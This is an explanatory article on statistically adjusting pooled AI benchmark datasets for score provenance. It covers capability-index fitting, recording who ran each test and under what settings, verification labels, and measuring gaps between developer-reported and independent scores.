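# Statistical adjustment for the provenance of AI benchmark scores in pooled datasets

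## What pooled capability datasets contain

A pooled capability dataset combines AI test scores from many publishers so that analysts can compare models and follow progress over several years. Each test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for grading the answers. Some scores come from the companies that built the models, and others come from outside evaluators, who often use different software and settings. A score's provenance covers who ran the test, what software and settings they used, and whether anyone checked the result. Statistical adjustment for provenance estimates how much these differences affect scores and corrects for them where the data allow.

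### Why analysts pool scores

The main reason is that benchmarks saturate. Once the best models answer nearly every question correctly, a benchmark can no longer separate them. GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, appeared in November 2023. By September 2026, the top three models on the *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard run by Vals AI, an independent evaluator, had scored 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%, and the company had stopped running the test on new releases.

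Conversely, very hard benchmarks cannot distinguish between weak models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that GPT and GPT-2, two early OpenAI models, would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a collection of extremely difficult mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable. Any one benchmark is therefore informative over only part of the capability range that matters for long-run analysis.

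Two models can be compared directly only if someone ran both on the same benchmark, and often nobody did. Pooling allows indirect comparisons through chains of shared benchmarks. Suppose models A and B both have scores on an easy benchmark, while B and C both have scores on a hard one. A and C share no benchmark, but B's two scores indicate how much harder the second benchmark is, which is enough to compare A and C indirectly. With many such links, an analyst can put a model from 2023 and a model from 2026 on one scale.

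It is usually too expensive for an evaluator to run every test itself, though doing so would avoid mixing scores from different publishers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that maintains one of the main pooled datasets, takes results from outside sources partly because some benchmarks would cost too much for it to run.

### One score taken apart

The *GPQA* page on LLM Reference, a website that republishes benchmark results, lists a score of 93.1% on GPQA Diamond for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. LLM Reference copied the score from a data file from Epoch AI, which ran the test in July 2026. "Source" here always means the party that ran the test, so the source of this score is Epoch AI.

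The score is for one configuration, meaning a model version with fixed settings such as reasoning effort, tools and number of attempts. Here, reasoning effort was set to maximum. Epoch also ran Kimi K3 at high effort, where it scored 91.9%, and at low effort, where it scored 84.9%. The three results span eight points, although the model, source and questions were the same.

Epoch AI used a harness built on Inspect, an open framework for running evaluations. A harness is the software that sends test questions to a model, extracts its answers and grades them. Its details can affect scores considerably. For example, Epoch AI gives credit on GPQA only for answers in the exact form "Answer:" followed by a letter. Under that rule, Yi-34B-Chat, an older model, averaged 15% over 16 runs, below the 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions. Poor formatting explains at least part of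 the low score, and a harness that accepted other formats would have produced a higher one.

Unlike GPQA Diamond, a benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified needs a scaffold, which is the tools and control loop that let a model act as an agent during a test. SWE-bench Verified needs one because the model has to find and fix bugs in real software projects, which takes many steps.

Moonshot published a score of 93.5% for Kimi K3 at maximum effort. This is a developer-reported score, meaning one published by the company or group that built the model. Epoch's score of 93.1% is independent because Epoch ran the test and did not build the model. The two scores differ by 0.4 points, well within Epoch's standard error of about 1.5 points.

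Scores reported by developers and scores measured by independent evaluators do not always agree. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024, while Epoch AI obtained a mean of 55%, plus or minus 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch believes that different evaluation settings explain the gap, but it could not trace the exact cause because those who run benchmarks often do not report the prompt and temperature they used (temperature controls how random a model's output is). An analyst who stores only the model's name and a percentage cannot tell whether the score came from the developer or an independent evaluator.

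### The capability scale

To turn such scores into one measure, Ho and colleagues fitted an equation that also underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, Epoch's continuously updated ranking:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

The symbols have the following meanings:

- score(m, b) is the predicted score of model m on benchmark b, between 0 and 1.
- C_m is the capability of the model. On Epoch's scale this number is the model's ECI.
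- D_b is the difficulty of the benchmark, defined as the capability at which a model would score 50%.
- α_b is the slope of the benchmark. A steep slope means that scores climb quickly as capability passes the difficulty level.
- σ is the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a value between 0 and 1.

The approach resembles item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. That theory uses pass or fail results on individual questions, but Ho and colleagues used average scores on whole benchmarks because question-level results are unavailable for many of them.

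The data alone do not determine the scale's zero point or units. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does multiplying them all by a number and dividing the slopes by it. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI's *Methodology* now sets it by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

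In the same document, ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. For a model with an ECI of 150, the term inside the sigmoid is 0.21 × (150 − 145.4) = 0.966, so the predicted score is 1/(1 + e^(−0.966)), or about 72%. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has the same difficulty but a slope of 0.08, so the same model's predicted score is about 59%.

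The equation also reproduces saturation. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record ECI of 174 in November 2026, five points above GPT-6 Astra. From those values, the equation predicts scores of 99.8% and 99.3% on ARC-AGI, a gap too small to be of much use, and 91% and 87% on WeirdML.

Epoch changed its fitting method that same month. Ho and colleagues had used least squares, which picks the values that minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced a version that estimates a probability distribution for each capability, difficulty and slope. The new version keeps the equation above and adds a noise level for each benchmark, so scores can scatter more widely around their predictions on some benchmarks than on others. Bogaart and colleagues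 report that the switch moved scores by only about one ECI point on average for models stronger than GPT-4.

### Where Epoch's scores come from

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Scoring every model on every benchmark would have produced 6,802 scores, so about four in five were missing. They had already dropped models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, since a model with few results does little to link benchmarks.

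The paper divides its data into internal and external. The internal data came from Epoch's own runs, which used consistent setups and tested many of the same models across benchmarks. It covered only five benchmarks: FrontierMath, GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5, a mock version of the AIME mathematics contest, and SWE-bench Verified. The external data came from all other sources. Different models on the same external benchmark generally had different scaffolds, and how much the setups varied depended on the benchmark. Ho and colleagues excluded the many specialised agents built for SWE-bench Verified, reasoning that such systems rarely have scores on other benchmarks and could distort the capability estimates.

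The lists have since grown to 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, which Epoch generates from the same configuration file as the index. *Included benchmarks* also splits the old external category into leaderboards and developer reports.

| Where the scores come from | Benchmarks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's own runs | 13 | FrontierMath, GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified, SimpleQA Verified, Chess Puzzles |
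| Outside leaderboards | 32 | ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, Humanity's Last Exam, Terminal-Bench 2.0, WeirdML |
| Developer reports | 14 | MMLU, GSM8K, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, Cybench |

These are counts of benchmarks, not scores, and a benchmark with results for 200 models has far more weight in the fit than one with results for ten. The 13 internal entries include four for FrontierMath, which has two difficulty bands and two versions of each.

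For scores in the leaderboard row, Epoch AI prefers official leaderboards that a benchmark's creators maintain, and relies on those creators to verify the results that others submit. It knows less about these tests than about its own. A score's presence on an outside leaderboard therefore does not show who ran the test.

Of the 14 benchmarks in the developer-reported row, 13 date from 2016 to 2022, and the other is Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark from 2024. Epoch AI added older tests from model cards and technical reports (the documents that developers publish with a model) because a wider range of difficulty makes the capability estimates more precise. As a result, provenance is correlated with time period. Estimates for weaker, earlier models probably depend more on developers' numbers, and estimates for the newest models more on Epoch's runs and on leaderboards.

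Epoch also adjusts published scores before they enter the fit. It rescales each benchmark so that random guessing counts as zero. With four answer options, Kimi K3's 93.1% becomes (0.931 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or about 90.8%. Where a benchmark has a known share of faulty questions, Epoch raises the scores so that the best achievable result counts as 100%. This adjustment is large for the first version of FrontierMath, which had an error rate of 43% in its lower tiers. Where one model has several settings, Epoch keeps the highest score. A model can enter the index only if it has at least four rescaled scores between 10% and 90%.

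Anyone who cites the ECI should record the date of the data. Epoch AI's *Overview* still describes an index of 41 benchmarks, and the current list omits several that Ho and colleagues included, including LiveBench and Video-MME.

### An index with one source

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, runs the tests in its index itself. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of the Intelligence Index as a weighted average of nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. The firm wrote some of the tests and made its own implementations of benchmarks by other groups, such as FrontierCode 2.0 from the company Cognition. It publishes its prompts and settings, and aims to test all models under identical conditions.

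When all scores come from one source, any general strictness or leniency in the testing applies to every model and largely cancels out when models are compared. It may not cancel completely, because test conditions can differ between models. On GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long professional documents, models that accept images receive page images along with the text, while the rest receive only the text. The firm also departs from its standard temperature when a developer recommends another. These choices are reasonable, but they may help some models more than others.

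The larger limitation is that the scores are hard to extend over time, because a weighted average of nine tests requires a result on each, and Artificial Analysis replaces tests as they saturate. Version 4.1.1, also in use during 2026, had nine evaluations too, including GPQA Diamond, SciCode and GDPval-AA v2. Version 5.0.1 omits those three and keeps Terminal-Bench, Humanity's Last Exam and CritPt only as newer versions or subsets. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* now labels older standard tests such as MMLU-Pro and MATH-500 as legacy. Since the two versions average different tests, a long time series would require the firm to rerun old models on new tests, if those models are still available.

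Such reruns are expensive. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports a score of 65 on the index at an average cost of $26.54 per task. The ECI covers models back to 2023 because its fit can include old benchmarks and handle missing scores, but this coverage depends on accepting other people's measurements.

### The missing term

The capability equation has subscripts only for the model and the benchmark. If a developer and an independent evaluator report different scores for the same configuration on the same benchmark, the equation predicts one value for both. Epoch AI states that the fit uses only benchmark performance data. The new noise levels vary by benchmark but not by who ran the test.

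A consistent difference between sources still affects the estimates. If every score on a benchmark is too high by a similar amount, the fit mostly underestimates the benchmark's difficulty, and the order of the models changes little. The problem is worse when the inflation differs between models, as it can on the 14 developer-reported benchmarks, where each company may have used its own harness and settings. Part of the difference then enters C_m, and models from companies with more favorable test setups are estimated to be more capable.

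To see how much a difference in scores affects estimated capability, we can solve the equation for capability, which gives C_m = D_b + ln(s/(1 − s))/α_b, where s is the score. Suppose an evaluator measures 72% on ARC-AGI and a developer reports 77% for the same configuration. Taken alone, the first score implies an ECI of 149.9 and the second 151.2. A single inflated score among a dozen would move the final estimate by less than this 1.3-point gap. If most of a model's scores are inflated, averaging over benchmarks does not remove the error.

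Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may choose results that favor their models. To counter this, it includes its own runs and independent leaderboards, which report scores whatever the outcome. This reduces the developers' share of the data, but the fit still treats scores from model cards and from Epoch's own harness as the same kind of measurement.

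## Recording who ran each test, how, and whether it was checked

The best time to record a score's provenance is when the analyst collects it, because web pages change and test settings are hard to recover later.

The table below lists the fields to fill in for each score. The right-hand column shows a real example that Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) trace through their own system in *Evaluation Cards*. In this example, the AI company Writer tested Kimi-K2-Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, on GPQA Diamond in April 2026.

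| Field | What to enter | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Value and standard error | 84.34%; no standard error reported |
| Source | Party that ran the test | Writer |
| Relationship | Whether the source built the model | Third party |
| Publisher | Where the analyst found the score | Every Eval Ever repository |
| Configuration | Exact model version and reasoning effort | moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Thinking; effort not reported |
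| Harness | Name and version | wasp 0.3.0 |
| Prompt and sampling | Prompt template, temperature, output limit | Not reported |
| Tools | Search, code execution, scaffold | Not reported |
| Attempts | Tries per question and how they were combined | Not reported |
| Benchmark version | Question set, copy and subset | GPQA Diamond, from a copy named reasoningMIA/gpqa_diamond |
| Date run | Day of the test | 18 April 2026 |
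| Date retrieved | Day the record was made | 29 April 2026 |
| Verification status | Kind of check, by whom and when | None recorded |

The benchmark entry names a particular copy of the questions because copies can differ. Reuel and colleagues' system attaches a general description of GPQA to this score, which lists 448 questions, the size of a larger version of the test. The score probably comes from the 198-question Diamond set, since 0.8434343 is 167/198 to seven decimal places. The model probably had one attempt per question, because an average over several attempts would equal a whole number of 198ths only by luck. An analyst can store that inference, but in a separate column from what Writer reported.

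It also helps to keep the original spelling of every name next to the standardised one. Reuel and colleagues match variant names of models and benchmarks automatically. When they checked 200 of each by hand, the matching was right for 98.3% of models but only 77.4% of benchmarks. A wrong benchmark match records scores from two different tests under one name, so the difference between the tests looks like a difference between sources.

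An independent evaluator can still have a stake in the result, for instance if it competes with the developer. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation department (ISED), proposes that evaluators disclose potential conflicts of interest along with their methods, model settings and uncertainty. A notes column is enough to record this information.

### Copies of one measurement

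Source and publisher need separate fields because websites republish each other's numbers. Epoch AI's 93.1% for Kimi K3 on GPQA Diamond, for example, also appears on LLM Reference. If an analyst found that number on three websites and counted it as three independent results, the apparent standard error would fall from 1.5 points to 1.5/√3, or about 0.9, although nobody had tested the model again. The score would also have three times its proper weight in a least-squares fit. Any fault in Epoch's run would be in all three copies, so their agreement would not be evidence that the number is right.

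Two linked tables help keep copied scores from being counted as separate measurements. The first has a row for each measurement, and the second has a row for each place the measurement appeared, with the value shown there and the date. The analyst fits the model only to the first table. Identical digits for the same configuration and benchmark version are strong evidence that two scores come from one measurement, although rounding can hide the match. If the analyst cannot trace a suspected copy to its origin, dropping it is usually safer than counting it twice.

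Model developers also copy scores. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, had language models code 40 technical reports on open-weight models and used a script to check the quotations they gave. In 22 of the reports, some or all of the comparison scores came from other reports. Developers reran the comparison models in only eight. A rival's score in a developer's table may therefore come from the rival, a leaderboard or a new measurement, and the analyst has to find out which before recording the source.

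### The Every Eval Ever schema

Analysts can start from an existing format. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a shared schema, which is a fixed list of fields with rules for what each may contain, and a public repository that covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks by May 2026. Each record describes one run, with blocks for the source, model, settings and results, and can link to a file of individual answers.

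The source_type field in the source block records whether the contributor copied a result from a paper or leaderboard or took it directly from a run. Another field, evaluator_relationship, records how the evaluator relates to the model's developer. Batzner and colleagues describe three values: first_party for the developer, third_party for an independent party, and self for the people who contributed the record. Reuel and colleagues, who build on the same data, instead list first-party, third-party and collaborative.

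The relationship field cannot replace the harness field. LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model, scored 63.7% on the knowledge test MMLU with the HELM harness and 48.8% with lm-eval-harness. The repository keeps both scores as valid records, and users can see from the harness field why they differ.

In July 2026, the *Review summary* of the schema from the EvalEval Coalition, the network of evaluation researchers behind the project, listed inconsistent use of the relationship field as an open issue. For example, a score that a developer reported for its own model can reach the repository through LLM Stats, a website that gathers scores from elsewhere, and look independent. A proposed fix would set the relationship according to who produced the score and still record LLM Stats as the aggregator.

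The same caution applies to the organisation name. About 71% of the repository's results list alphaXiv, a site built around research papers, as the source organisation, but alphaXiv presumably did not run those tests. For any record from an aggregator, an analyst should check the relationship against the original document.

Batzner and colleagues also leave the analyst to deal with duplicates. Every run gets its own identifier, and the repository's validator warns about likely duplicates but accepts them. The validator checks for a matching model, benchmark, metric and evaluator, so it could miss a copy submitted under another organisation's name.

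### Evaluation Cards and missing settings

Evaluation Cards combines these run records with descriptions of the benchmarks. It places each score on a five-level path:

- Family: a group of related benchmarks, such as MATH.
- Composite: a named collection that presents several benchmarks together, such as Artificial Analysis' suite.
- Benchmark: one test with its own questions and scoring, such as MATH-500.
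- Split: a part of the benchmark, such as algebra.
- Metric: the scoring rule, such as accuracy.

Unlike a label such as "MATH", the path shows which test a score belongs to. It has no level for the configuration, so that needs its own field. Reuel and colleagues give two Artificial Analysis scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, 99.4% and 98.9%, and different reasoning efforts could explain the gap.

The system also gives each score a provenance signal, which shows whether the score is first-party, third-party or collaborative and whether several parties reported it. According to the EvalEval Coalition's *How the four signals are computed*, the multi-party flag turns on whenever more than one record exists for the same model, test and metric. Two copies of one run would be enough to trigger it, so the flag is not evidence of a second measurement.

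Reuel and colleagues used the system to measure how much information is missing. Of 50,461 entries, each a combination of model, benchmark path and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic reproducibility field. Most tests required only two such fields, temperature and the limit on output length. Tests of agents also required a plan and run limits, and no agentic entry had either. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and third parties had reported, developers' records filled an average of 0.0% of the basic fields, compared with 16.6% for third parties' records.

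A setting may be missing because the developer never published it or because it was in a footnote that the import software did not collect, so the 0.0% does not prove that developers kept their settings secret. Reuel and colleagues argue that the gaps would appear on any platform that took in the same sources. This is plausible, but the original model cards may contain more than the imported records do, and someone building a smaller dataset should read them before entering "not reported". Even the third parties left about five in six of the basic fields empty, so readers often cannot confirm from these records that two scores came from the same settings.

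The live EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards* site has newer figures, which look much better:

| | Paper, June 2026 | Site, 11 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 50,461 | 134,652 |
| Entries with at least one gap | 96.5% | 78% |
| Output limit missing | 95.6% | 77% |
| Sampling settings missing | 93.9% (temperature) | 76% (all sampling fields) |

Most of this change may come from new definitions and new data. The site now checks eight items, including the harness, its version and the test set, and several fields can satisfy each one. For example, a value for top_p, another sampling setting, now counts as disclosure even if the temperature is missing. Some items apply only to reasoning models or agents. The check skips the reasoning budget if a record does not indicate whether the run involved reasoning, so a record can pass by disclosing less. Someone would have to apply one definition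 to both snapshots to find out whether reporting has improved.

The site also classifies 92% of entries as third-party and 8% as first-party. If some of the third-party entries are developers' own scores republished by aggregators, the true first-party share is higher.

### What "verified" can mean

A "verified" label can refer to at least four kinds of check, which leave different errors undetected.

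| Check | What happens | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Full rerun | Another party runs the whole benchmark on the same configuration | Faulty questions or grading rules |
| Log inspection | A reviewer reads or regrades submitted answers without running the model | The submitter may have sent only its best run |
| Platform reproduction | A leaderboard operator runs the submitted system on its own machines | The submitter's setup may favour its model |
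| Developer endorsement | The developer cites or accepts an outside score | Any error in the original test; the developer may ignore worse scores |

Batzner and colleagues reran 14 HELM benchmarks on three models and compared individual answers with those from the official runs. On one benchmark, the two runs had used different examples despite following the same recipe. On another, the official answers from Pythia, an open model, were empty and had scored zero, while the new answers had text and scored slightly above zero. A reviewer could have spotted the empty answers in the official logs, but would have needed a rerun to learn what the model scored when it did produce answers.

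A full rerun also produces a new score, which should get its own row. If the developer reported the original score, the two can form a matched pair, which is a developer-reported score and an independent score for the same configuration on the same benchmark version.

Current leaderboards show why the label alone is not enough. The ARC Prize Foundation, which created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, tests models itself. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the foundation scored GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 at 99.9% with a particularly powerful harness and 63% with the standard one. Both scores are independent, but they differ by about 37 points. OpenAI's own post gave 99.99%, and the company pointed to the foundation's 99.9% when it explained that figure, which endorses the foundation's score but does not change its source.

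The "Verified" in SWE-benchVerified means that human reviewers screened the benchmark's 500 tasks, but a score on it may be unchecked. Batzner and colleagues write that their import software reads "verified submission directories" for this benchmark, which could easily lead an analyst to mark every imported score as checked.

Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, ran the tests for its Open LLM Leaderboard itself, but its model pages can also show results that other people post. The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* encourages developers to post their scores there with a link back to the record. The link helps an analyst find the origin of a score, but adding it does not involve checking the test.

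Khare makes the same argument about citations in general in *A benchmark result without lineage is just a screenshot*. An article that cites a report has not verified the run that the report cites. Passing a repository's format check does not verify the run either. Every Eval Ever's validator confirms that the required fields are present and have the right type, but it does not check whether the score is correct.

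One score can go through several checks, so a single yes-or-no column loses information. It is better to have a column for each kind of check, with the checker's name, the date and the share of questions covered. Whether a checked score should count for more in the fit is a separate statistical question.

### Coding unknown values

The most common entry in many of these columns will be "unknown", and software can easily treat it as a shared condition. In Every Eval Ever's repository, the platform that served the model is unreported for 184,929 runs and listed as "unknown" for another 42,260, together about 99% of the total. If an analyst gave each platform a fixed effect (a separate constant in the regression) and treated all the unknowns as one platform, the regression would estimate a single constant for 227,189 runs on an unknown mix of platforms. That constant would have no clear meaning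 and would shift whenever the mix changed.

The same mistake can create false matches. Two records with no harness listed may have used different harnesses, but software that joins tables will match the text "unknown" with "unknown". Standard SQL databases avoid this if the missing value is stored as a null, because they do not treat two nulls as equal. The Python library pandas does match nulls when it merges tables, so the analyst has to exclude rows with nulls in that field first.

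A second column can explain why a value is missing. Khare separates claims that the evidence does not support from claims that do not apply to it, and treats missing entries as a third case. For benchmark settings, five codes should cover most needs:

- Reported: the source published the value.
- Inferred: the analyst worked it out and noted how.
- Not reported: the analyst read the original document and did not find it.
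- Not applicable: the setting has no meaning for this test, such as a tool list for a test without tools.
- Not yet checked: nobody has read the original document.

The last code keeps a gap in the analyst's own work from being blamed on the publisher.

Every Eval Ever's import software for lm-eval-harness gives an individual answer a score of zero and marks it incorrect when the log has no numeric result for it, even though the EvalEval Coalition's stated principle is never to fill in a score that a developer did not publish. Anyone who recomputes averages from those files should look for such zeros, since they may be missing results rather than wrong answers.

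Incomplete records can still be useful. When comparing sources, an analyst can label a pair of scores "unconfirmed" if the harness or any important setting is unknown for either score, then run the comparison with and without those pairs.

### Dating each snapshot

Published scores can change within hours. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in a blog post on September 3, 2026, and Forlini compared archived copies of the page with the version live the next evening. The table shows some of the figures she tracked, including those for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Times are US Eastern.

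| Figure in OpenAI's post | Sept 3, 2:23 p.m. | Sept 3, about 5:20 p.m. | Sept 4, evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Astra | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

Astra's FrontierMath score stayed the same, but its lead over Fable 5.1 changed from 9.8 points to 19.6 and then to 14.6. An analyst who collected the page on the first evening and recorded the date only as "September 2026" would have a 2% hallucination rate that was no longer on the page a day later.

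Not every change favoured Astra. Fable 5.1's score on HealthBench Professional, a medical test, rose from 56.6% to 58.1%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluation scores vary by a few points depending on the exact model checkpoint, scaffold and run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of available performance.

The reason for a revision affects how to record it. On OpenAI's internal version of ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, GPT-5.6 Sol's score changed from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI then considered going back to 5.5% because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. The two scores describe different configurations, so they belong in separate rows. For other companies' models, OpenAI usually takes scores from published leaderboards, so a new Fable 5.1 figure may reflect a different choice of published score rather than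 a new test run. The post lists scores as "the maximum at any effort", so the reasoning effort may differ between benchmarks.

The analyst should therefore record the date and time of every retrieval and archive a copy of the page. Every Eval Ever requires the retrieval time but leaves the date of the test optional, since publishers often omit it. When a publisher changes a number, the analyst should keep the old row and add a new one that points to it and gives the reason for the change, if known. Batzner and colleagues propose the same rule for their repository, where a corrected record replaces the original for future use but the original stays available so that earlier analyses can be reproduced. Evaluation Cards also changes between snapshots, and the EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Evaluation Researchers* advises users to cite the snapshot date with any figure they take from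 it.

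## Measuring the gap between developer scores and independent reruns

Comparing developers' scores with independent ones requires matched pairs. The gap in each pair is the developer's score minus the independent score.

Developers rarely publish independent scores alongside their own. Türkoğlu found third-party evaluations in only eight of 40 technical reports, so an analyst usually has to pair the scores in a developer's document with another organisation's data.

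### Building matched pairs

Donahue (2026), in *Close, But How Close?*, assembled 194 matched pairs for a project on American and Chinese AI capabilities at SPAR, a fellowship programme for AI safety research. The project's methodology page, *How We Built This*, describes a pipeline that other analysts could adapt. The pipeline starts with 5,031 scores from Artificial Analysis, 2,315 from LLM Stats (which collects developers' own numbers) and 353 from Epoch AI (177 of them developer-reported). The 194 pairs use at most about 5% of those scores. Most of the rest are excluded because only one collection covers the benchmark.

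The pipeline first identifies which names refer to the same model. A language model groups the names used for each organisation, such as "Google DeepMind" and "Alphabet", and then groups the model names within each organisation. It gives every match a confidence between 0 and 1. If the confidence is below 0.85, the pipeline repeats the question three times at rising temperatures and accepts the match only if all three answers agree. The same language model can make the same mistake three times, so a sample of matches is still worth checking by hand.

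The two scores also have to come from the same configuration. If an analyst mistakenly paired Moonshot's maximum-effort GPQA Diamond score for Kimi K3 with Epoch AI's low-effort score, the gap would grow from 0.4 points to 8.6.

Next, the analyst matches benchmark versions. Donahue's pipeline treats the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME mathematics contest as different tests, but a benchmark's name does not always change with its version. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that a June 2026 update to FrontierMath corrected 135 problems and removed 12. A developer's score from May and an independent score from July could both be labeled FrontierMath but come from different tests.

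The number of questions can differ too. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure trouble. The 23 missing problems could account for up to 4.6 percentage points of the full score.

The analyst then compares the settings, including the prompt, tools, scaffold and number of attempts, and grades how closely they match. Donahue uses three tiers, and the last column below lists a suggested use for each.

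| Tier | Donahue's rule | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | Model, benchmark and method all match | Main estimate of the gap |
| Silver | One of the three is uncertain | Second estimate, alongside gold |
| Bronze | The method is known to differ | Studying the effect of settings |
| Excluded | Different model or benchmark | None |

These rules do not cover a pair with two uncertain matches, which should probably rank below silver. They are also hard to apply to settings such as temperature. When the metadata are missing, Donahue's pipeline uses a language model to judge whether the methods match, but the model cannot recover settings that nobody published. Developers' records rarely include these settings, so a cautious analyst would give most pairs silver at best.

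Donahue flags any gap more than three standard deviations from the mean for its benchmark as an outlier. This rule fails in small groups because an extreme value also inflates the standard deviation. One of n values can lie at most (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from their mean. For ten pairs the limit is 2.85, so the rule cannot flag any gap, however large. Donahue has 194 pairs over 15 benchmarks, an average of about 13 each, and some benchmarks probably have ten or fewer. Its own audit lists arbitrary outlier thresholds among the project's serious problems.

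A flagged pair needs inspection before anyone removes it. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends checking a score that disagrees with another run in this order:

1. Decoding settings, such as temperature.
2. The generation budget, which may cut answers off before they finish.
3. The extractor that picks the final answer out of the text.
4. The rest of the harness.
5. The backend that serves the model.

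The fault is often in the independent rerun. Epoch AI tested open models through many hosting companies and found that some returned empty or truncated answers. Others returned rate-limit errors, which Epoch scored as failures in this experiment. Amazon Bedrock did not receive the reasoning-effort setting for one model, which then performed the same at all three levels. Each of these faults can create a positive gap even when the developer reported its result accurately.

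An analyst should remove a pair only after finding a reason the two scores are not comparable, and should record that reason. Donahue's gaps have a longer tail on the positive side, so automatically deleting extreme values would tend to lower the average gap.

### Why o3 on FrontierMath is not a matched pair

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved over 25% of FrontierMath. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, reports that Epoch AI published its own results on April 18, 2025, after o3's public release. Epoch's score was about 10%. Statements from the organisations involved, carried by BusinessGhana, explain why the two scores are not directly comparable, although the apparent 15-point gap drew wide attention.

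| | OpenAI's score | Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Over 25% | About 10% |
| Model | Pre-release version | Public version, tuned for chat and product use |
| Compute | "Aggressive" settings | Smaller than in the pre-release version |
| Problem set | Probably 180 problems, from November 2024 | 290 problems, from February 2025 |
| Scaffold | Internal, possibly more powerful | Epoch's own |

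The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the pre-release model, confirmed that the public model was different and that every released compute tier was smaller than the pre-release version. Under Donahue's rules, either the difference in models or the difference in problem sets is enough to exclude the pair.

OpenAI's December results also included a lower score that matched Epoch's. An analyst could therefore record a gap of about 15 points or about zero, depending on which OpenAI score they copied, and neither gap would measure the effect of who ran the test. Separately, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned the benchmark's 300 core problems.

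### Epoch AI's comparison on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI compared developers' GPQA Diamond scores with its own for eight models released between 2023 and 2025, choosing each developer's best-performing model among those it had tested. In the table, z is the gap between the two scores divided by Epoch's standard error, and p is the probability of a gap at least that large, in either direction, if the scores differed only because of random error in Epoch's score.

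| Model | Developer | Epoch AI | Gap | Standard error | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 | −0.06 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
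| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 | −1.00 | 0.32 |

No p value is below 0.05, and Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. The comparison rules out large gaps for most of these models but provides much weaker evidence about small ones.

The eight gaps sum to 5.3 points, so their mean is +0.7. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the mean is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors, divided by eight:

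√(2.2² + 3.2² + 3.2² + 2.8² + 2.0² + 2.6² + 2.7² + 2.7²)/8 ≈ 1.0

This gives a 95% interval from about −1.2 to +2.5 points, so the data are consistent with an average gap of zero or of two points.

The eight nonsignificant tests do not rule out a small, consistent gap, because each test is insensitive to gaps of that size. A gap is significant only if it reaches 1.96 standard errors, which is between 3.9 and 6.3 points for these models. If every developer's score were truly two points too high, all eight tests would still be nonsignificant about 35% of the time, given the standard errors in the table. The main sign of a small, consistent gap would be an excess of positive gaps, and six of the eight are positive.

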